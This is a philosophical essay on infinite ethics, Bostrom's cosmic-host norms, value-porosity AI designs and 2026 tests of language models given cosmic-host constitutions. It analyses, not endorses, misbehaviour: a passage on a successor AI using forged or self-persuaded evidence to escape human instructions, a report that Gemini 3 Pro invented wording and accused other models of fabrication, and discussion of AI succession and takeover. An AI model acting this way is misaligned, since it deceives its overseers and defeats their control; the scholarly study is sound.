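In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) asked what happens to moral theories that add up value if the universe contains infinitely many people. He began with a finite universe, where the amount of harm matters rather than its share of the total. The Holocaust destroyed millions of lives, and it would matter just as much if a hundred thousand other planets had had holocausts of their own, even though it would then be a tiny share of all the suffering there has been.

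In an infinite universe, the amount no longer shows up in the total:

∞ + 1 = ∞

If infinitely many moons have life, sparing one more leaves the total value of living moons unchanged. If the universe contains infinite bad as well as infinite good, the net total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Either way, someone who judges acts by the total has to conclude that causing a holocaust is no worse than preventing one. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis and thinks any theory that implies it must be changed or rejected.

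Averages don't help, because a finite change spread over infinitely many people doesn't alter the average. In theories that combine concern for everyone's welfare with other duties, such as keeping promises, the concern for welfare can no longer guide choices. The problem arises even if we aren't certain that the universe is infinite, because any real chance that it is makes the expected total infinite or undefined.

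People can escape Pascal's wager by denying that they want heaven infinitely much. Bostrom points out that someone who adds up value can't use this reply. If infinitely many lives are each worth at least some fixed positive amount, their total value is infinite whatever anyone wants.

### Counting only what a decision changes

Sandberg and Manheim answer that the value of a decision depends only on its impact. Whether the makers spare the moon or mine it, everything beyond their reach stays the same. The difference in value between the two plans is therefore finite, and the makers can compare them without knowing the total value of everything.

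Bostrom had already considered this approach. He imagines an endless row of people whose lives are alternately worth 1 and −1, and supposes that you can raise one of them from 1 to 2. The sum is undefined before and after, but the change is clearly +1, so by this rule you should make it. He finds the rule agreeable, but thinks it fits badly with a theory about totals, because it requires people to do good even when doing so doesn't improve the total.

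This is less of a problem for Sandberg and Manheim than for most, because they think "value" has no meaning apart from a comparison or a decision. But someone who wants to improve the world as a whole would still want to know how a change of 1 improves it.

Sandberg and Manheim treat Boltzmann brains in the same way. Long after the stars have died, random movements of particles might very occasionally assemble a brain that thinks and feels like a human one. If this period never ends, infinitely many such brains will exist, and their experiences may matter morally. Sandberg and Manheim reply that nothing we do can affect these brains or how often they arise. Later in the preprint they make a weaker claim, that our actions may have an impact, but a fundamentally unpredictable one. This claim is easier to defend and is enough for most decisions. For example, the makers have no reason to expect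 mining the moon to lead to happier Boltzmann brains than sparing it.

Sandberg and Manheim allow one exception, which undermines their argument more than they acknowledge. If someone could destroy space-time, for instance by making empty space collapse into a state of lower energy, they accept that the value of Boltzmann brains could influence the decision. But that decision would determine whether infinitely many of these brains ever exist, so the difference between the options would be infinite, and their limit wouldn't hold.

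### A small chance that physics is wrong

The limit also depends on current physics being roughly right, and Sandberg and Manheim agree that it is reasonable to give a very small probability to laws that allow infinite value. Bostrom had argued that even a very small probability is enough to bring paralysis back. In some cosmologies, we could affect infinitely many people even if nothing can travel faster than light. One example is a spatially infinite universe that goes through repeated cycles. If we live in a simulation, the simulators might live under laws that allow infinite rewards.

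Suppose the makers think there is one chance in a million that sparing the moon would lead to infinite value, and an even chance that mining it would. The expected values are:

- Sparing: 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞
- Mining: 0.5 × ∞ = ∞

By ordinary arithmetic the plans are equally good, even though one is far more likely to succeed. Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion that any probability that they are wrong about the limit on value would make the expected value infinite and finite comparisons pointless.

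One of their replies is that new physics has tended to add limits rather than remove them. Relativity, for example, allows fewer kinds of motion than Newton's mechanics did. This is a reason to lower the probability of infinite value, but any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is still infinite.

Sandberg and Manheim's lower limit on usable probabilities, about 1 in e^(10¹²³), is far too low to exclude a one-in-a-million chance, so the successor's makers would need a much higher one. Bostrom warns that a limit high enough to exclude infinite worlds would also exclude a meltdown at any particular reactor, which he considers less likely than an infinite universe. His warning applies less to Sandberg and Manheim, because they need to exclude only worlds where we can *affect* infinite value, and these are less likely than infinite worlds in general.

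One could instead appeal to Sandberg and Manheim's reason for having a limit, which is that a rational person must be able to become convinced that an outcome has occurred. Infinite value might fail this test, because finite evidence can never distinguish an infinite universe from an extremely large one. But scientists routinely accept exact laws on finite evidence. No measurement could distinguish a force that weakens with exactly the square of distance from one whose exponent is very slightly different from 2, yet physicists prefer the exact law because it is simpler. They might accept a theory with infinite consequences for the same reason.

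Another reply appeals to caution about risk. Someone might prefer a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200, but if she expected many such offers, she would do better to keep taking the gamble. Sandberg and Manheim point out that this argument for maximising expected value doesn't apply to the laws of physics, which we can't gamble on repeatedly. They are right, but moderate caution doesn't avoid the problem. Even if the makers squared every probability, so that one in a million counted as one in a trillion, multiplying that probability by an infinite value would still give infinity.

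Sandberg and Manheim also mention a proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, in which the theories bargain like members of a parliament and none can take over the decision. That might limit the influence of a theory that posits infinite value. The proposal doesn't help someone who is confident in her moral theory but unsure about physics.

The makers could instead refuse to consider any possibility that involves infinite value, however likely it is. Bostrom shows how this can distort a decision with the example of a research council choosing between two groups of physicists. One group wants to study a theory on which the universe is infinite, and the other a theory on which it is finite. The first group has a slightly better application, and funding a group does more good if its theory is true. A council that ignores infinite worlds would have to ignore every case where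 the first group is right, so it would fund the second. Ignoring only the worlds where our actions have infinite effects would cause fewer mistakes of this kind, but nobody would adopt that rule either, except to avoid the problem.

Some people conclude that infinity isn't the real problem, since a tiny chance of 10¹⁰⁰ units of value can dominate a decision almost as easily as a chance of infinite value. That seems right, so even if the makers of a successor intelligence were certain that value had a limit as high as Sandberg and Manheim's, very improbable rewards could still dominate their decisions.

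### Infinite totals of different sizes

Ordinary sums have only one positive infinity, so they make all infinitely good worlds equal. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord replaces this single infinity with the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes and follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. He had suggested the idea to Bostrom in 2004, and *Infinite Ethics* examines a version of it.

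The method keeps track of the running totals. Imagine an endless row of moons, each with life worth 1. The running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and Ord uses the symbol ω for the infinite number that this sequence represents. We can compare that world with two others:

| World | Value of each moon | Running totals | Ordinary sum | Hyperreal sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every moon spared | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ∞ | ω |
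| First moon mined | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ∞ | ω − 1 |
| Richer life on every moon | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | ∞ | 2ω |

The third world is the best and the second is the worst, because at every step the third has the highest running total and the second has the lowest. Mining the first moon makes the world as a whole worse by exactly 1. If this method works, Sandberg and Manheim can explain why the makers may ignore the unreachable moons. Those moons add the same amount on either plan, so the makers can subtract it.

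The running totals of some infinite sums keep switching between positive and negative. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, so whether the sum counts as positive depends on whether we give priority to the odd or the even places in the sequence. A mathematical device called an ultrafilter makes this choice, but we have no basis for picking one ultrafilter over another. With some, the sum is ω/2 + 1/2, and with others it is −ω/2. Ord notes, though, that adding 7 to one of the terms raises the sum by 7 whichever ultrafilter we use. The makers could therefore know how much value would be lost by mining a moon, even if there were no fact about whether the universe is good or bad overall.

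Tarsney and Wilkinson reach a similar view in their paper on longtermism. They argue that if people can affect only a finite part of an infinite world, many ways of extending ordinary totals to such worlds let them reason as if only that part existed. They think serious problems remain if our actions could have predictable infinite effects.

Ord's method also has the drawback that the total depends on the order of the terms. Bostrom illustrates this with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms. In one arrangement, two of every three guests are happy, and in another, one of every three is. The guests can get from the first arrangement to the second by swapping rooms, without anyone becoming happier or sadder, yet the hyperreal total falls from about 2ω/3 to about ω/3. People who think value depends only on how well individuals' lives go will find this hard to accept.

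The order is harder to choose in space, where no moon comes first. Ord starts from a point and adds up the value inside a growing sphere. Suppose a row of worlds is endless in both directions, with a world worth 0 in the middle, worlds worth −1 to its left and worlds worth 1 to its right. If we start in the middle, the total stays at 0. If we start ten places to the right, it rises to 20 and stays there. Ord acknowledges that physics gives no reason to prefer one starting point, and that relativity adds further difficulties. Observers in relative motion disagree about distances and about which events are simultaneous, so they would disagree about what lies inside the sphere at a given time. For a single moon, none of this matters as long as the makers use the same starting point for both plans.

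The hyperreals also allow a better answer to the worry about unknown physics. If the makers have a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of ω whether they spare the moon or mine it, that chance adds ω/1,000,000 to the expected value of each plan and cancels out when they compare the two. They can then choose by comparing the finite remainders, so the mere possibility of infinite value is no longer enough to paralyze them.

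Infinite stakes cause trouble when a choice changes their probability. Suppose one host would reward the makers for sparing the moon and a rival host would punish them for it, with probabilities p and q. If the stakes are ω and sparing the moon gives up a finite value c, the expected gain from sparing it is (p − q)ω − c. Unlike with ordinary infinities, this gain is defined. But if p exceeds q by one part in a trillion, the makers should spare the moon whatever finite value they give up, and if q exceeds p by the same amount, they should mine it whatever finite value they give up. Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem. He argues that knowing nothing about either host doesn't solve it, because p and q would have to be exactly equal, and it would be almost miraculous if all our hunches about such things cancelled out.

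Ord also considers the more reassuring possibility that the most likely route to infinite value is for our descendants to discover new physics and use it well. In that case, even a fanatic would mostly want humanity to survive and build a decent society. Ord accepts that his method is fanatical and suspects that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand. It might be *better* to give up everything for a tiny chance of ω, but permissible not to.

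### Evidence about places we can't reach

All of this assumes that a decision matters only through what it causes. In evidential cooperation in large worlds, the makers of a successor intelligence treat their choice as evidence about what similar civilisations choose, including those they can't affect. Someone who reasons this way would also count value beyond the accessible universe.

Bostrom thinks it is plausible that an infinite universe contains infinitely many exact copies of each of us. He suggests treating all the copies of a person as one large agent, which he writes as "YOU". If one copy saves a drowning child, that is evidence that the others are saving children too.

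Suppose that every tenth civilisation in an endless row will decide about its own moon as the makers do. Sparing a moon costs a civilisation 1 and benefits others by 3. On evidential reasoning, the makers' choice to spare their moon goes with a net gain, apart from rounding, of:

(3 − 1) × ω/10 = ω/5

This gain is infinite, and nearly all of it is in places that the makers can't reach.

Sandberg and Manheim find it "a bit perverse" to base ethics on decision theories like this one. Most people who defend non-causal decision theories argue that they lead to better consequences, so it seems odd to them to use these theories to reject the ordinary view of consequences, though they admit that doing so is not inconsistent. Their complaint seems too strong. An evidential theorist can rank outcomes exactly as a causal theorist does and disagree only about how a choice should change which outcome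 we expect.

Sandberg and Manheim make a better point when they say non-causal theories don't imply infinite value by themselves. If the whole universe is finite, the makers have only finitely many copies, and the value linked to their choice is finite too. The limit would then be much higher, because it would have to cover the whole universe.

Even in an infinite universe, evidential reasoning often leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. If another plan did twice as much good for each civilisation that chose it, its total would be 2ω/5 instead of ω/5, the same ratio as for a single civilisation.

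Evidential reasoning may even make fanaticism less of a problem. Suppose the makers think there is a 10% chance that the universe is like the endless row above. Sparing the moon then has an expected gain of ω/50. If mining it would raise the chance of some strange reward of ω by one part in a trillion, that increase is worth only ω/10¹², 20 billion times less. Bostrom makes this point in more general terms, but warns that the advantage disappears if we allow still larger infinities, because a reward of ω² would outweigh ω/50 at any ordinary probability.

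Makers who are unsure which decision theory is right might give evidential theory a weight of only 1% and causal theory the rest. The evidential gain of ω/5 would still count as ω/500, which is more than any finite loss. If they objected that a decision theory can't have a probability, because it is a method for choosing and not a claim about the world, they would still need some way to choose between the methods.

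### Accepting both views

Someone can accept the finite limit and still think that distant civilisations have a claim on us, because the limit doesn't determine whose standards we should use. The makers can affect the moon even if they can't affect the civilisation that cares about it. An executor who buries a woman as she asked does nothing that she will ever experience, but he still chooses between outcomes in this world, and her wishes can be his reason. Likewise, the makers could rank finitely many futures by a norm that comes from beyond the accessible universe.

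Bostrom's three moral grounds for respecting cosmic norms are therefore compatible with the limit. The host's norms might be part of morality, its wishes might deserve some deference, or its opinions might be evidence about what is right. In each case, the makers have to accept that beings they can't affect may give them reasons to choose differently about things they can affect. Sandberg and Manheim say that unreachable places are irrelevant to decisions, and anyone who holds both views has to read this as a claim about outcomes only.

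The prudential ground is harder to combine with the limit. Rewards from neighbours that the machines will meet are compatible with it if those neighbours live under the same physics. For rewards from simulators, the makers would have to assume that the simulators' world is also finite, which nothing in our physics could confirm. If the makers rely on evidential cooperation, they must accept that value beyond their reach matters too. They could then keep the total finite only by assuming that finitely many civilisations make correlated choices. Otherwise they need something like Ord's method, and the finite limit applies only to what they cause.

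The makers also need a policy on small probabilities. Bostrom thinks cosmic cooperation deserves some effort even if it has only a small chance of working, while the finite limit is useful only to someone who ignores the small chance of infinite value. A cut-off could allow both. If the makers ignored anything below one in a million, they could consider a 1 in 1,000 chance that a host cares about the moon and ignore a 1 in 10 million chance that their choice has infinite effects. But some of the hosts Bostrom has in mind, such as simulators and gods, are also among the most likely sources of infinite rewards. It would be hard to defend assigning a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a host cares about the moon but less than a 1 in 10 million chance that it can offer an infinite reward.

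The makers could avoid this by capping how much any outcome can count, so that even an infinite reward would have a finite weight. Ord objects that a cap would change our values in ordinary finite cases too. An extra happy life couldn't always add the same amount, because the total would have to level off as it approached the cap. The makers would have to accept that sparing a living moon does less good in a universe that already has many others.

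## Building a successor that respects cosmic norms

The makers of the self-copying machines can't program cosmic norms into them before launch, because they don't know what those norms are. They can still choose how the machines will behave after learning more. Bostrom thinks any superintelligence we build should become a good cosmic citizen, one that respects the host's norms as its powers grow, cooperates broadly, and contributes to the wider community without over-asserting itself.

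Bostrom compares building a successor that respects cosmic norms to raising a child. Parents have moral and prudential reasons to bring up children who respect their community's norms and help the people around them. A good citizen can still spend her evenings and most of her wages as she likes. Similarly, cosmic norms might let a successor use part of the resources it controls for "self-interested or idiosyncratic purposes". They might also give it a legitimate say in how the norms develop.

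But parents know most of the norms they are teaching, and teachers and neighbours correct the child when the parents get one wrong. The makers have no such help. They can make the machines willing to learn what others expect and reliable in keeping agreements, but they can't test whether the machines would recognise a cosmic norm. A child also starts out weaker than most people, while the machines would be the strongest power in their region from the start if no other civilisation is within reach.

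Bostrom expects superintelligences to recognise the reasons for respecting cosmic norms, but he doesn't assume that all of them would act on those reasons. A successor that cared only about its own goals would comply whenever doing so served those goals. Where the reasons were purely moral, a successor would comply only if it cared about morality for its own sake. Its makers would therefore have to build in that motive for cases where nobody could reward or punish it, such as when it finds life on a moon that no other civilisation will ever see.

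Bostrom doesn't list care for its makers among a good citizen's duties. But he objects only to an *exclusive* focus on the welfare of humans and other life on Earth, so a good citizen could still care a good deal about them. People may also be members of the community whose interests a good citizen respects, and a successor could spend its own allowance on them, as grown children often support their parents. None of this guarantees that a successor will look after its makers. If they want it to, they would do better to design it that way than to hope that cosmic norms require it.

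### Human wishes alone

Most research on aligning AI tries to make it do what people want. Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which a superintelligence would do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and had reflected together for longer. Bostrom compares promoting only our own species' welfare to selfishness. He compares insisting that our norms prevail, whatever the consequences, to the arrogance of someone who flouts social norms. He adds that our attitude would arguably be worse, because we are so inferior to the cosmic host. That last step is doubtful, because a weak party that insists on its own way is rash but threatens others less than a strong one does.

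For most ordinary tasks, the two aims recommend the same thing. They come apart when people's wishes conflict with what others in the cosmos expect:

| Choice | Successor that follows human wishes alone | Good cosmic citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease on Earth | Yes | Yes |
| Keep an agreement with a strong neighbour | Yes, because breaking it would endanger people | Yes |
| Spare a living moon that nobody else will see | Only if people would want this | Yes, if cosmic norms protect such moons |
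| Claim every galaxy within reach | Yes, if people would want them all | Only the share that the norms allow |

If people decided after reflection that they wanted to respect the host, CEV would produce a good cosmic citizen without anyone designing one. But if further reflection convinced them that the host had no claim on them, the CEV successor would start mining living moons, while a successor designed to be a good cosmic citizen would still have a reason not to.

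Conversely, an AI that wanted only our solar system would cause little trouble for civilisations in other galaxies but would be a disaster for us.

According to one argument, the makers could give the successor any goals they liked without being unfair to the host. The argument assumes that civilisations like ours built all the host's members, that these members want certain states of the world rather than things for themselves, and that every goal we might choose is already common among them. If so, our successor would resemble members the host already had. Bostrom thinks this argument is very shaky, because some members may have quite different origins and cosmic norms may reflect power rather than numbers. He suspects that the host would care less about which goals a newcomer had than about how cooperative it was, which depends partly on how easily resources could satisfy those goals.

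### One galaxy for certain

A resource-satiable goal can be largely satisfied with a modest share of resources. Bostrom thinks human values are mostly like this, and he illustrates it with a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. Both options average one galaxy, but nearly everyone would much rather have the certain one.

For an agent that gains equally from every galaxy, the two offers are worth the same. For an agent with a satiable goal, they aren't. Suppose the value of x galaxies is:

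u(x) = x / (x + 0.01)

One galaxy is then worth 0.990 and 100 galaxies are worth 0.9999. The gamble is worth only about 0.01, much less than the certain galaxy.

Satiable goals also make sharing easier. Suppose two successors find 100 unclaimed galaxies between them, and each has an even chance of winning a war over them. One has the satiable goal above and the other values every galaxy equally. If they fight, each can expect about half of what it would get from winning outright. If the first takes one galaxy and the second takes 99, each gets about 99% of what it would get from winning outright. If both valued every galaxy equally, no division could give both more than half, so they would gain from peace only by avoiding the damage of war.

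Bostrom suggests it may be technically easier to give a superintelligence a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with human wishes. But such a goal wouldn't guarantee modest behaviour. A successor that needed only one galaxy might take 99 more as a buffer against attack, or to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Its makers would also have to limit the resources it would use to make success more certain.

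Some human values aren't satiable either. In classical utilitarianism, one more happy life adds as much value to ten billion happy lives as to ten. A successor that followed this theory would want every galaxy it could use. Sandberg and Manheim's limit on value implies that there is a best possible future in the accessible universe, but a utilitarian successor could reach it only by using everything there.

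### A Hail Mary pass

The makers may also fail to give the successor the values they intended. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, looked for a design that would still do some good in that case. A Hail Mary in American football is a long pass that a team about to lose throws in the hope that somebody catches it. He suggested making our AI follow the lead of superintelligences elsewhere, some of which might have values close to ours.

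In the earliest version, the AI would copy whatever it believed alien superintelligences were building. It would need a way to tell a good copy from a bad one. To us, a small person is a better copy of a large person than a cylinder with the large person's size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rank the cylinder higher.

Another version would have the AI work out what alien superintelligences would tell it to do if it could ask them. The AI would imagine one of them receiving a description of the AI's situation and a request for a program to run, and would then run the program it predicted the alien would send. That program might carry out humanity's reflective wishes or the alien's own. The programmers would have to define in code what counts as a superintelligence in the AI's picture of the world, and how to question one that isn't present.

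### Trading for cookies

Bostrom's newer idea, value porosity, gives distant superintelligences a reason to help. It works in five steps:

1. The programmers choose a "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte file.
2. They make our AI want superintelligences across the cosmos to produce cookies in their own territories.
3. Our AI can't do this for them, but each of them could make a cookie for almost nothing.
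4. A distant superintelligence that works out what our AI wants makes a cookie, because it expects our AI to give some weight to its wishes in return.
5. Our AI predicts this and does so. If some of the superintelligences care about civilisations like ours, they can use their influence to have it help us.

The two sides never communicate, so the exchange depends on prediction, like the other forms of cooperation without contact. Bostrom calls the value porous because, like a sponge, it spreads through a large volume and leaves room for other things. Help through a local AI also has an advantage over help from distant superintelligences, which know nothing about the particular people alive on Earth.

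He combines the porous value with whatever main goal the AI has:

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

U₁ measures success at the main goal. U₂ is the fraction of relevant superintelligences that make a cookie, and γ sets how much that fraction matters. The last term is tiny and gives the AI some interest in cookies even when U₁ is zero. When U₁ is negative, a slightly different formula applies so that cookies still count as an improvement.

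Suppose the programmers fail and the AI's main goal is to make paperclips, with 10¹¹ galaxies of raw material. Let γ be 0.1, and suppose that a trade would persuade 1% of the superintelligences to make cookies when none would have done so otherwise. The most galaxies, x, that the AI would give up is found from:

(10¹¹ − x)(1 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 10¹¹

The answer is about 10⁸ galaxies, though Bostrom mistakenly gives 10⁹. He then supposes that the distant superintelligences capture only 1% of the gains from trade, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values control only 1% of that group's decisions. He concludes that we would still get a thousand galaxies. His formula gives about a hundred, but that would be more than enough for people with satiable values. If the trade could persuade all the superintelligences instead of 1%, the AI would give up as many as 9 billion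 galaxies.

#### Why the recipe is hard to write

A good cookie must require few resources to make and be easy for us to program. A superintelligence should be able to guess the recipe, but a civilisation at our level shouldn't, because it would have little to offer in return. Cookies also shouldn't arise by accident. Guesses needn't be exact, since a superintelligence would have the resources to make a septillion different files.

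Bostrom explains why the human genome wouldn't work as a recipe meant to attract AIs that came from people like us. In a small universe, nobody else would share our genome, so nobody could guess it. A universe large enough to contain other people with our genome would also contain a vast number of other species whose AIs wanted their own genomes. A superintelligence of any origin could then make almost any genome and expect to please somebody.

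U₂ is also hard to define. If it were the fraction of regions the size of our observable universe that contained a cookie, and only one such region in 10²⁰⁰ had a superintelligence, no trade could raise it above 10⁻²⁰⁰, so the AI would ignore cookies. Using the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie avoids this problem, but rewards a superintelligence for copying itself to gain more weight in the count. Counting only those that arose independently removes that reward, but gives each of them a reason to stop others from arising.

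Large numbers create two more problems. If too many superintelligences compete for our AI's favour, each one's share of influence may be worth no more than the resources needed to make a cookie, so Bostrom would count only the nearest superintelligences. And if too many AIs want cookies, ours might get them without giving any influence in return, so he would count only cookies that somebody made in order to trade with our AI. That requires programmers to define what would have happened otherwise.

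None of this would make the AI a good cosmic citizen, because it would trade influence to anyone who guessed the recipe, cruel or kind, without considering what cosmic norms required. Bostrom suggests filters that might select kinder partners, such as superintelligences that began as brain emulations, if we had reason to think these were friendlier. The trade also depends on correlations or predictions that many decision theorists doubt.

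The design also assumes that programmers write the AI's goals as a formula. Developers now train their leading models on text and feedback, often with a written set of principles called a constitution, so there is no obvious place to insert γ. Utility diversification, which means giving a system several values instead of only one, can still apply to models trained this way. Bostrom imagines that only duck-like things are valuable, but we don't know whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one. An AI that valued both would be safer than one that valued either alone, and it could often satisfy both with the same duck. He warns against adding values that might be evil, which is a reason to be cautious about giving weight to a host whose values we don't know.

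### A weight that grows with the evidence

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes extending CEV beyond humans. At any given time, the superintelligence would do whatever best fulfilled the reflective wishes of all sentient beings then in existence, including animals and any digital minds that could feel.

Critics object that CEV would already protect animals if people cared about them on reflection, and that if people didn't, it is unclear what would justify including them. Moret answers that a superintelligence could affect non-humans in ways that matter morally, whatever people want. Another objection is that digital minds might have extreme wishes or outnumber us. If 8 trillion of them shared the world with 8 billion people, people would make up 0.1% of the total. Moret points out that the AI would follow what beings would want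 after reflection, not what they want now. This helps if reflection makes them more considerate, but a mind could reflect for a long time and still want everything for itself.

Taken literally, Moret's rule also covers sentient members of a cosmic host. But the successor couldn't learn the wishes of beings beyond its reach, and under relativity there is no single answer to which distant beings exist "at the same time" as an event here. The rule also doesn't protect a moon whose microbes can't feel. Designers who wanted the successor to consider cosmic norms could give those norms their own weight, starting small and increasing it as evidence about them improved.

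Let w be this weight. Suppose that mining the living moon is worth 5 by the wishes of the beings at home and −40 by cosmic norms, while sparing it is worth 0 by both. The value of mining is:

5(1 − w) − 40w = 5 − 45w

Mining is better if w is below about 11%. A successor that starts with a weight of 5% would therefore mine the moon, since mining scores 2.75. One whose weight reached 20% would spare it. But a successor that mined the moon early couldn't bring it back if its weight later rose.

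It can avoid this by taking future evidence into account. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the successor will learn enough within a century to raise w to 50%, and a 90% chance that it will learn enough to lower w to zero. Its average weight is still 5%. If it waits, it will spare the moon in the first case, for a score of 0, and mine it in the second, for a score of 5. Waiting therefore scores 4.5 on average, minus any loss from the delay, so it beats mining now unless that loss is more than 1.75.

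Choosing the numbers is the hard part. Cosmic norms don't come with a scale, so replacing −40 with −400 would have nearly the same effect as making a small weight ten times larger. A weight that rises with evidence would also invite fraud. Anyone who could forge evidence of a host's wishes could take partial control of the successor, and a successor that wanted to escape human instructions could persuade itself that the host disagreed with them. The makers would need to fix in advance what counted as evidence, and perhaps set a maximum weight.

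### What language models chose

A series of tests in 2026 tried a similar design on language models. In *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the constitution started as 37 clauses modelled on an early description of Anthropic's principles. Six AI delegates proposed amendments to each clause. Five represented human traditions (Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-ethical and the Kyoto School of Buddhist philosophy), and the sixth represented the cosmic host. A model then combined the amendments into two constitutions, one based on a 10% probability that a host exists and the other on a 90% probability.

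The project page describes these percentages as the host delegate's voting weight, but the write-up of the tests calls them credence in a host. These can differ greatly, since someone could be 90% sure that a host exists and still think it deserves very little say.

Language models also wrote the 30 scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. The models' usual choices between human welfare, less suffering and the host's presumed wishes have already come up as evidence about whether minds converge. What matters here is whether the constitutions changed them:

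| Model | Usual priority | Effect of the 90% constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reducing suffering | Chose the host's wishes less often |
| Opus 4.5 | Human welfare | Chose human welfare 18 points less, suffering 15 points more and the host 4 points more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No strong default | Chose the host 35% of the time, up from 18% |

With the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host only about 3% of the time. It therefore seemed to respond to how much the constitution said about a host, while the other two models mostly kept to their own priorities or shifted towards reducing suffering. With 30 scenarios and three runs, the 4-point change in Opus 4.5 amounts to fewer than four answers.

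Another constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only general reasoning about choosing a policy for many similar agents. It moved Gemini 3 Pro 25 points towards the host, more than the 17 points from the 90% document. This could mean the model was following the decision theory rather than reacting to talk of aliens. But the shorter constitution also left out a rule that gave priority to preventing severe suffering, and that omission alone may have made the host's option more attractive.

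The suffering rule changed several models' answers in a scenario where trillions of simulated beings suffer intensely. Without a constitution, these models had chosen the host's option. They rejected it after reading the 90% document, which was supposed to make them more sympathetic to the host. One argued that no trustworthy cooperator would accept such suffering as collateral damage. If that is right, the test had labelled the wrong answer as the host's. The labels are guesses, because nobody knows what cosmic norms require.

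In two separate group discussions, Gemini 3 Pro misread the 10% constitution. It claimed that the document stated about 90% confidence in a host and invented wording to support this, although two other models corrected it with quotations. In one of the discussions, it accused them of making up a more comfortable document. A successor that misread its own instructions in this way could give the host far more weight than its makers intended.

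Developers have since superseded all three models in the table. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and the 90% constitution moved its replacement only 12 points towards the host. A model's answer to a story is also weak evidence of its conduct, because the model gives up nothing by choosing it and may recognise the genre. Reading a constitution in a prompt also differs from being trained on one. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* includes games meant to test whether the constitutions change behaviour in strategic situations. These games are closer to real conduct than the stories are, but they still can't show how a system with real power over a galaxy would treat it.

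### Whether other values would do as well

Everything so far assumes that it matters a great deal whether human values shape the future, a view Yudkowsky has long defended. He thinks human values have many parts, such as friendship, challenge, discovery and novelty, and that losing even one could ruin the future. A mind with all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. In his view, a future that isn't shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth.

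Part of this is the engineering claim that human values are too complex to write down and that a careless attempt would produce something like a paperclip maximiser. Someone could accept that and still think an alien civilisation with its own complex values would create a wonderful future. The claim about worth is harder to test because we would have to judge alien values by our own standards. If "complex" just means "like ours", it is trivial that only values like ours are complex. If it means something wider, we may fail to recognise it.

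How much a future loses by missing one part also depends on how the parts combine. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection of essays, considers the view that a future's value is the product of several factors, which would make a near-perfect future fragile. With ten factors, a future scoring 90% on each would be worth only about 35% of the best possible one, and a future scoring zero on any factor would be worth nothing. If value were instead the sum of ten equal parts, a future lacking one would still be worth 90% of the best. Yudkowsky's conclusion is much easier to defend if value is a product.

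*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against making the prevention of existential catastrophe the only long-term priority. It says this priority would be justified if likely futures clustered at two extremes of value. If they don't, a future with non-human values might be much better than extinction and still much worse than the best we could achieve.

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith examined what looks like one of the worst cases, a "locust" world in which agents that only want more resources have taken over. He asked whether it would be as bleak as it sounds, since its inhabitants might cooperate, seek the truth and perhaps appreciate beauty. Agents that settled many galaxies would probably need at least to cooperate and seek the truth. But a locust might value truth only because inaccurate maps would make it waste fuel, and people who prize curiosity for its own sake may find little to admire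 in that.

In Bostrom's account of human morality, people came to value things for their own sake after finding them reliably useful, which gives some reason to hope that locusts might come to value cooperation in the same way. But a designed mind could keep its means and ends strictly separate and never change like this. The world would be even bleaker if nobody in it were conscious.

Some people welcome AI taking over from humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that we should prepare for this succession rather than resist it. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale gives one reason to expect a successor that does more than make paperclips. He thinks a truly autonomous intelligence must be able to question and revise its highest goals, as an artist may discover what a work should be only while making it. By that standard, a machine that could never question its goal of making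 paperclips would not be truly autonomous, however skilled it was.

This may be a good reason not to call a paperclip maximiser "autonomous", but it wouldn't stop anyone from building one. An autonomous intelligence could also revise its goals in a direction we would rightly hate. Defenders of succession can reply that human history is full of cruelty, and that spreading our values might spread it further. That is a good reason to improve our values, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary successor would have better ones.

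The answer affects how much depends on alignment. Finnveden has estimated how much of the space we could reach would go to alien civilisations if we never settled it. Suppose they would settle half of it, and what they did there would be worth a fraction f of what we would do. If a future in which we settle all of it is worth 1, then settling it adds 1 − f/2. That is the full 1 if alien values are worthless, and 0.6 if they are 80% as good as ours. The case for spreading human values gets weaker as f rises, but it never disappears within this range.

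### What living people may claim

Even if a non-human future would be just as good as a human one, that wouldn't justify a successor in killing the people now alive to make room for it, because living people have claims that a comparison of total value leaves out. Similarly, a couple can't throw you out of your house, let alone kill you, just because they would make better use of it and be happier there.

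Those claims are strongest for life, safety and some control over one's own affairs. A claim to decide what happens in every galaxy for ever is much weaker. Nobody needs that much control to live well, and other civilisations may have claims there too. Someone can therefore reject succession by force while accepting that human values shouldn't fill the universe.

A successor could meet the stronger claims by giving up very little. Ord estimates that the accessible universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so setting one aside for humanity would use 0.000000005% of them. A successor that valued every galaxy equally would lose about the same proportion of what it could otherwise achieve. But it would still need a reason to give up even that much. A paperclip maximiser with no other concerns, for example, would take humanity's galaxy too.

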